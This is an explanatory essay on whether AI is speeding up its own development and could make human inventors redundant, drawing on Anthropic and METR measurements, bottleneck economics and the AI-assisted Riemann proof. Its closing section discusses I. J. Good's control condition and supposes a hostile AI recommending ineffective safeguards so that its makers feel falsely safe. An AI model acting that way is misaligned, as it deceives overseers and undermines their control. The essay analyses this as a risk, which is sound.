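According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that its records trace to Claude. The records have gaps, and other programs generated some of the remaining lines, so people probably wrote less than a fifth of the code by hand.

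The share shows who wrote the code, but not whether the company did more research as a result. The typical engineer also added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure means for productivity. He argues that if the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. He adds that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested on its blog that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little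 value.

The answer depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding. Suppose she spends half her time on code and half on everything else, and every finding requires both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, she could produce twice as many findings, and she would write only twice as much code. To write eight times as much code with the same amount per finding, she must have spent at least seven eighths of her time coding before. If she spent less, she is now writing more code for each finding. A reader who replied to Kwa described something similar on his team, which could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

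Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that the Claude Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October the average in informal polls was about twelve times for users of the best internal model. These answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and had found in its own research that people judge such gains poorly. One person's gain also doesn't carry over to the whole company if everyone then waits for the same computers or decisions.

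### Carrying out research and choosing it

Direct tests avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. But the models can be compared with each other because they all started from the same program. On this task, at least, Claude went from roughly a skilled person's level to far beyond it in a year.

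In that exercise Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success. To test whether Claude could choose well, Anthropic searched real research sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Across 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

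Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor, so it also tested the models on 127 moments when the human choice was strong. Their suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with these scores would improve on 42 per cent of them, and a researcher who always followed its advice would lose more often than she gained. The 64 per cent score on the poor choices is good evidence that newer models give better advice than older ones, but it does not show that they choose research directions better than people do.

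Anthropic also had teams of AI agents carry out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success as the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

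### An index of automation

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" such work. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

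According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

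An index of levels can rise steeply when ability has risen only a little, because if many tasks are just below the line between AL3 and AL4, a slightly better model moves them all across it. So the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent does not mean that Claude contributed more than 26 times as much in August as in February. The 26 per cent also does not translate directly into speed. If that share of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, but the index does not measure how much.

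### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's "time horizon" is an attempt to put all models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts need to do it. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, after doubling every seven months in earlier years.

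A company can't necessarily rely on a model with a five-hour horizon for five hours of work. METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon was 27 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. METR had so few long tasks that its range for the longer figure extended beyond 20 hours, which it attributed to noise.

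In spring 2026, METR could determine only that the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. So the best-known record of progress in this kind of work shows a clear acceleration since 2024 but can't show whether the pace has changed since spring 2026. To measure longer horizons, METR would need tasks that take people weeks, and it would have to pay people to do them.

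### Whether progress has become faster

A company could give more and more of its work to AI without improving its models any faster, if the remaining human work limited the pace or if new ideas became harder to find. In September 2026 the published evidence was mixed. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz cites that estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in his newsletter, thezvi. By contrast, the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen steadily by about 14 points a year for two years.

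Stronger evidence appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the pace since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

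METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On these figures, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. The effect of AI on the company's progress is therefore far smaller than the twelvefold gain that its employees reported. METR's interviews suggest that progress still comes mainly from people who use AI as an assistant. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during this period, though no faster than before, so the result does not show what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips.

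METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the published text. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

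The result can be reconciled with Epoch's steady line because the two indices share a method but use largely different tests. According to hugobowne's notes on the organisation, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal tests, leaving so little overlap that the scores are not directly comparable. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. The best guess, he says, is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and work by agents, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. If so, models may be improving faster at AI research than they are overall. That would help the loop, but it would be a less impressive step towards a machine that surpasses people at everything.

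Estimates of the acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR reached a higher figure because it included newer models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz, who had expected something like METR's result, argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the models of mid-July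 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Others had expected much less. According to thezvi, METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But METR's findings come from a single company, so they do not show how fast the rest of the field is moving.

Older doubts concern machines that improve themselves without people. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that every experiment in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had come up with every major design advance. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) supports his claim about the experiments. It reviewed systems that rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. Most of them stopped improving after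 a few rounds, and they relied on tests that people had designed. None had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Anthropic's acceleration, by contrast, came from people using one model to build the next. It is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but not that AI can replace the people in charge of it.

### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagreed about this before the measurements existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected, roughly, that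 AI would first become very good at programming and then gradually take over the research.

They disagreed about how hard the last part would be. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a new idea could remove. Fifteen people, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth researching, and many of them expected the second to be harder for AI. Anthropic's test results so far are consistent with that. One doctoral student said ideas might be hard for a model to learn because nobody can tell beforehand which one will change the field, so there is little to train on.

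The disagreement could arise because company researchers are closer to the work and have watched earlier objections fail. It could also come from selection and incentives. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, which have investors to impress, while academics told the interviewers that colleagues may take them for cranks if they raise the subject. The interviews can't separate these explanations. The numbers also don't represent AI researchers in general, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations.

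Some participants named signs that would change their minds. One said AI would need perhaps five more doublings to reach 40-hour tasks. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, at most about 1.3 doublings short of 40. Others wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's employees now say it does, but judging by METR's figures, progress may only double even when people report a gain that large.

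Anthropic expects that, if the trend in time horizons continues, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

A project that takes three months of full-time work is about 500 hours long, or five doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, starting in spring 2026, AI would succeed at projects of this length half the time by the end of 2027. If each takes seven months, it would reach that level by early 2029. These rough estimates assume that the trend continues well beyond the range that METR can measure.

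In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, AI research speeds itself up within a few years. Mowshowitz estimates from METR's findings that Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario.

The trend could also flatten. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Chips or electricity could also run short. Anthropic does not think a stall is likely, because none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off yet.

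### Signs that the loop sustains itself

Researchers have not agreed on what would count as recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group in October 2026 that soon ran into this problem. Recursive self-improvement has already begun if the term covers a process in which people do some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, but there is no public evidence that it has begun if the term requires that people contribute only hardware and approval.

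Outsiders can test only a little of this themselves. Conitzer, a computer scientist, asked a publicly available AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, then tried a series of improvements at his request. The resulting model was poor, as he had expected with so little computing power. AI can evidently carry out many of the steps, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could produce a successor better than itself.

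In judging whether progress is compounding, it matters less who does the work than whether the pace keeps rising. One doubling of the pace is not enough evidence, because in the growth model progress can jump when AI takes on more of the research and then slow down again. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' progress at its old rate. If it makes another two years' progress by October 2027, its pace will have stayed at the new level. If it makes closer to four, with computing power and staff growing no faster than before, there will be good reason to think that the gains are compounding. A smaller rise would be hard to detect, since METR's interval for the first doubling runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

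METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that judgement and changed its mind several times during the investigation. A company could get a better answer by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their results with those of the other teams. If each new model increased the difference by more than the one before, AI's contribution would be growing, regardless of employees' impressions.

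Changes in who makes the decisions might show up sooner. Models would improve on good human choices about half the time, instead of a fifth. People would rarely have to intervene when an AI worked on a day-long task. Scientists would accept AI agents' answers to open questions. In Anthropic's index, some kinds of research would reach AL5, where AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human help. Most of these signs would appear inside the companies first. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it.

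## Getting from better AI to every other invention

If AI excelled only at computer science, it could design its own successors, but people would still have to invent medicines, batteries and farm machinery. The transfer step requires AI to be as good at everything else as it is at computer science. The redundancy step requires that people have nothing to add, even as its assistants or supervisors.

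### The case for a general speed-up

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to speed up progress in every field because it would do research better than people, but he did not say how much faster progress would be. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for Forethought, by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast. This growth makes little difference to science while AI cannot do most of a researcher's work. Once it can, and its total effort matches that of human researchers, it would far exceed theirs within a year or two. They conclude that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, even though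 experiments and other physical work would slow it down.

A rough calculation shows how much effort it would take to do a century of research in a decade. If human research effort grew by 4 per cent a year, people would do about 1,250 times as much research over the next hundred years as they do this year. To do all of it in ten years, the world would need to sustain 125 times its present effort. If λ is 0.75 in the growth model, so that larger numbers of researchers duplicate more of each other's work, it would need about 240 times. AI effort that started level with human effort and grew 25-fold a year would pass 125 times after 18 months and 240 times after about 20.

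These figures imply that there would soon be more than enough researchers. But the calculation covers only cognitive work, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour at every stage of every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse took their growth rate from systems that cannot yet do this.

### The arithmetic of weak links

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey objects that thinking is only part of invention. He made the argument in a Project Syndicate column that ran in the Taipei Times in March 2026 and in Arab News as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, an AI system may find a promising drug in an afternoon, but the drug helps nobody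 until someone tests it, manufactures it and gets approval to sell it. Frey expects people to move to these later stages as machines take over the early ones.

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, and those take time because cells live at their own pace. Similarly, physicists who became a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly agrees that AI will significantly speed up discovery, but he denies that a superhuman system would produce discoveries the minute, or even the year, it appeared.

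The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the idea a mathematical form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). They describe production, including the production of ideas, as a large set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the others, which increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Farms, for example, became so productive that food now takes up a small share of spending in rich countries, and further gains in farming add little to the economy as a whole. In the model, a single essential task that machines cannot do may be enough to prevent runaway growth.

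For a process whose stages follow one another, the effect is easy to calculate. If a project takes ten months and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, it still takes one month, so it is only ten times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
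|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times overall | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The top row supports Frey and Kelly. If half of the work can't be sped up, even infinite intelligence would only double the overall speed. But a century of progress in a decade requires just ten times the normal speed, so MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept everything in the table and still be right if the slow stages take up no more than a tenth of the time. If those stages take up half, a century's progress would take fifty years, however intelligent the machine. The dispute is mostly about how large the slow part is and whether the machine could shrink it.

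The formula also gives the time one project takes, which is different from how many inventions a field produces. As an invented example, suppose a new drug takes four years to find and six to test and approve. If finding it took no time, patients would wait six years instead of ten, a modest gain. But if better design also raised the share of drugs that pass their tests from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would still take six years. Kelly's argument rules out instant cures but not a very large increase in the number of cures.

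### Which links a superintelligence could remove

A superintelligence could replace some experiments with simulations, but Kelly argues that a simulation is faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out. In his view, people can check what they left out only by comparing the simulation with the real thing, which runs at its own speed. He adds that a complete simulation of a human body would run more slowly than the body.

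How much this matters depends on how much a simulation can safely omit. Astronomers can calculate a century of planetary motion in seconds because they can ignore almost everything about a planet except its mass, position and velocity. Biologists do not yet know which parts of a cell they can ignore. A superintelligence would presumably have to find this out by experiment too, though it might choose its experiments better and run many of them at once. Each result could then expand what it could simulate. The hardest cases are those in which the effect being studied takes a long time to appear. A direct test of whether a treatment prevents dementia over twenty years takes twenty years. Researchers could use an early sign of the disease instead, but they would first have to show that the sign predicts who will develop it.

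Manufacturing is also slow because a new product may need new machines, which need parts that other factories have to make. A superintelligence could speed this up by designing products that existing factories can make, and robots could do much of the work. It would still have to wait for the first robots and new factories, many of which people would probably build.

Frey especially stresses tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down. When Henry Ford began to mass-produce the Model T, delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited his factories because no blueprint contained what they needed to know. They had to see the order of the work, the tools and how people on the shop floor solved daily problems. Competitors found Toyota's production system hard to copy for the same reason. Frey expects AI enthusiasts to suggest that companies record everything with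 cameras and sensors, but he argues that workers under surveillance may not share what they know and that European privacy law would forbid much of the recording.

The Ford example can also support the other side. The delegations travelled because they could learn by watching, and a machine with cameras and hands might learn in the same way. In a factory without people, it might not need to copy human routines because it could develop its own by trial and error, and there would be no workers' privacy to protect. Frey's objection is stronger for the years before such factories exist, when the machine would depend on people who know how older factories work and who might have good reasons not to teach it.

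Approval is the step that a superintelligence could least easily remove without people's consent. The AI could prepare better evidence and answer a regulator's questions immediately, but people may want to decide for themselves which risks to take. Approval can delay an invention for years, but the regulators who approve a vaccine and the volunteers in its trial did not invent it.

This distinction weakens Frey's conclusion that people are becoming "the world's most decisive bottlenecks". Some stages are slow because they need human permission, and others because cells take time to grow. These delays postpone inventions but do not require people to invent anything. Good's prediction is in doubt only where a stage needs human ingenuity. Stages that rely on tacit knowledge are the most likely to need it, because people who get a new factory to work solve many small problems that its designer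 never foresaw, which is a kind of invention.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and is one of the most confident forecasters, names nearly the same obstacles as Frey. According to Business Today, he believes that AI is already intelligent enough to outperform the best people everywhere, and that it still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Frey thinks these obstacles will keep people at the centre of invention, while Wang expects AI to accelerate research in biology, weapons and economics beyond what people can follow. Neither measures how quickly the obstacles are shrinking.

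### Mathematics as the easiest test

Mathematics has fewer bottlenecks than almost any other field because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or regulator. If AI's abilities transfer to other kinds of research at all, they should show up early in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

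OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, which covered 372 problems, within about a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The withdrawals are only about 0.4 per cent of the total, but one day is far too short to find most of the mistakes, since experts often need months to check a major proof. A machine that produces results in hours therefore leaves people with a long queue of proofs to check, which is the kind of shift that Frey predicts.

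Software can shorten the queue by checking proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

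*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the Lean language and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. The check took about a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. The proof could be wrong only if all of these programs missed the error.

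Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. In December its president said that the institute had not decided what to do about a proof made with AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

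Few people had expected the result so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the institute's seven prize problems by the end of the year. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If this proof contains either, it counts against Klainerman's view that current AI systems only move faster within existing frameworks.

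Nobody can yet say with confidence whether it does. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that some experts have called the proof brilliantly creative, but that Tao remarked that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". The result also doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps, which Alpöge admits he does not yet fully understand.

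### Tests outside mathematics

The tools that work in mathematics will not work in every field. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a blog post by a pseudonymous neuroscientist, notes that the proof checker Lean immediately rejects a false proof. A system can therefore try a vast number of approaches, keep the small results that pass, and build on them. Experimental data never give such certainty. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly, because so much of it is mathematics, but says that a missing proof almost never holds up biology. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that systems able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding.

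A case from biology shows how hard it can be to tell what an AI system has contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, Claude did not start from the public literature and find something nobody had suspected, though it may still have added an important step. To measure its contribution, someone would have to give a similar system only what was known before the group began and see how far it got.

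Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the company had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were already following. Some critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. Both disputes are about who found the promising direction. That matters more than who finished first in judging whether AI makes human inventors redundant, because an AI that relies on people to find the direction has not replaced them.

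Software offers a measurable test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Under the weak-link formula, making coding 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding had made up about 36 per cent of the work behind them. The real cause may differ, since some of the extra activity can be code that nobody needs. But most of the gain did not reach users even though software has no clinical trials and almost no manufacturing, so fields with more steps between an idea and its users could easily lose more.

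### Whether people still help

Frey's second objection is that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, not just people without it. He argues that intelligence comes in different kinds, so machines and people will have different blind spots and will continue to do better together than either does alone.

His example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions, a weakness that had gone unnoticed for years. They found it with the help of another program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes training a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, and people could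 then learn its method. The example shows that a superhuman machine can have serious blind spots and that a second machine may be the best way to find them. It doesn't show that an amateur sitting beside KataGo would improve its play in ordinary games.

If a person and a machine make different mistakes, working together helps only if they can tell whose answer to trust. Suppose the machine gets 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and the person gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share one on average. They will then disagree on 108 questions, and the machine will be right on 99 of those. If the person overrules the machine every time they disagree, she corrects nine mistakes and makes 99 new ones. She improves on the machine only if she can identify most of those nine mistakes without overruling many of its 99 correct answers.

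That gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine makes only one mistake in a thousand questions, it and the person will disagree on about 1,008 of 10,000 questions, and the machine will be wrong in nine of those cases. The rare corrections may then not justify the effort of checking its answers, unless a single mistake could be disastrous. Partnership can therefore end even while the machine still makes mistakes and the person still has some knowledge it lacks.

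The work on the Riemann hypothesis looks like a partnership partway through this change. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Alpöge's part mattered because he chose the route, but he also wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the most difficult kind of thinking. Neuroskeptic notes that within days other AI agents were publishing serious proofs with no human input.

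A human mathematician may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years, using a completely different approach. His former doctoral supervisor called it credible and without major gaps, though other mathematicians are still reading it. If it holds up, people could have settled the question without AI, only more slowly. It would also be some evidence for Frey's claim that human and artificial minds find different things. A second proof of the same theorem may turn out to be more useful to mathematicians than the first.

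A laboratory could directly test whether human researchers are redundant by randomly assigning research problems to AI agents alone or to agents with human partners, then comparing the results. It would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because human partners who help current agents may hinder later ones. The test would also have to cover several fields, because a result from mathematics, where answers are easier to check, would be little evidence of what would happen in a chemistry laboratory.

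### Comparative advantage

People might keep inventing even after machines are better at every kind of inventing. Two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes everything more efficiently, provided that its lead is larger in some goods than in others, because each then has a comparative advantage in something. The same reasoning applies to machines and people as long as there are too few machines to do everything.

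Suppose that every project in a laboratory needs one new design and one analysis of a failed test. In an hour, the laboratory's machine can produce 100 designs or 10 analyses. A chemist can produce one design or five analyses, so the machine is better at both. Working alone, the machine completes about nine projects an hour. If the chemist does only analyses, the machine can spend more time on designs, which raises output by half, to nearly 14 projects an hour.

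If the laboratory instead has 100 such machines, they complete 909 projects an hour without the chemist and about 914 with her. She still adds between four and five projects an hour, but this now raises output by only half of 1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before. Comparative advantage means that she can contribute something, but that contribution may be too small for anyone to notice.

The example also leaves out the time and effort of working with her. If somebody has to explain the results to her, wait for her answers and correct her mistakes, her help could reduce the total. She can do this work only if the laboratory still uses methods that a person can follow. If a machine redesigned the analysis to take place inside one long calculation, there would be no separate task for her.

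How long people keep a useful role therefore depends largely on how scarce computing is. While chips are scarce, someone with a rare disease might depend on a human researcher because the machines that could find a treatment faster are all in use. Good's prediction would then come true only as chips became plentiful, and it would fail if new uses for the machines kept growing faster than the supply of chips.

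### Needing to invent and choosing to

Much of the argument about whether mathematics will still need people is about what mathematics is for. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand. Alpöge's code does not yet meet that standard. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, according to The Week.

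On this view, people can never become redundant in mathematics, because their understanding is the goal, just as nobody can build a machine to go on a walk for them. Good's claim allows for that, because someone who does mathematics for its own sake doesn't need a new invention. But a patient wants a medicine that works, and she cares little whether a person understood it first.

Understanding also has practical uses. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining and refining it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him describing the most valuable part of this work as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". A clear proof helps others apply the idea elsewhere. For now, people need to do this work because most later researchers are human. If machines also did the later research, and could build on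 17 million lines of code as easily as on ten pages, the only reason to produce the shorter version would be that people wanted it for themselves.

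## Asking whether control can be assumed

Even if machines outdo people in every field of research and human partners no longer improve the results, people could stop inventing only if the machines invented on their behalf. I. J. Good addressed this with one condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He gave no reason to expect such a machine in the paragraph where he set that condition.

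### The circle in Good's condition

Good's condition is circular, since a machine that gives honest advice on how to restrain it is already cooperating. A hostile machine could recommend safeguards that do not work, and its makers would be in more danger because they would feel safe. The machine's advice can strengthen people's control over it, but only if they already have some.

The reasoning is less circular where people can check a machine's advice without trusting the machine. For example, independent programs can check the logic of a machine's proof of a theorem. A machine might also offer a proof that a design is safe. But a program can check a proof only if the claim being proved is stated exactly, and nobody has stated exactly what it means for a machine to serve people well.

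People could also start with a machine too weak to do much harm, control it by ordinary means, and then use its help to control a slightly stronger one. Good's condition skips these stages, since he expected the advice to come from an ultraintelligent machine, and by then it might be too late to find out that it was hostile.

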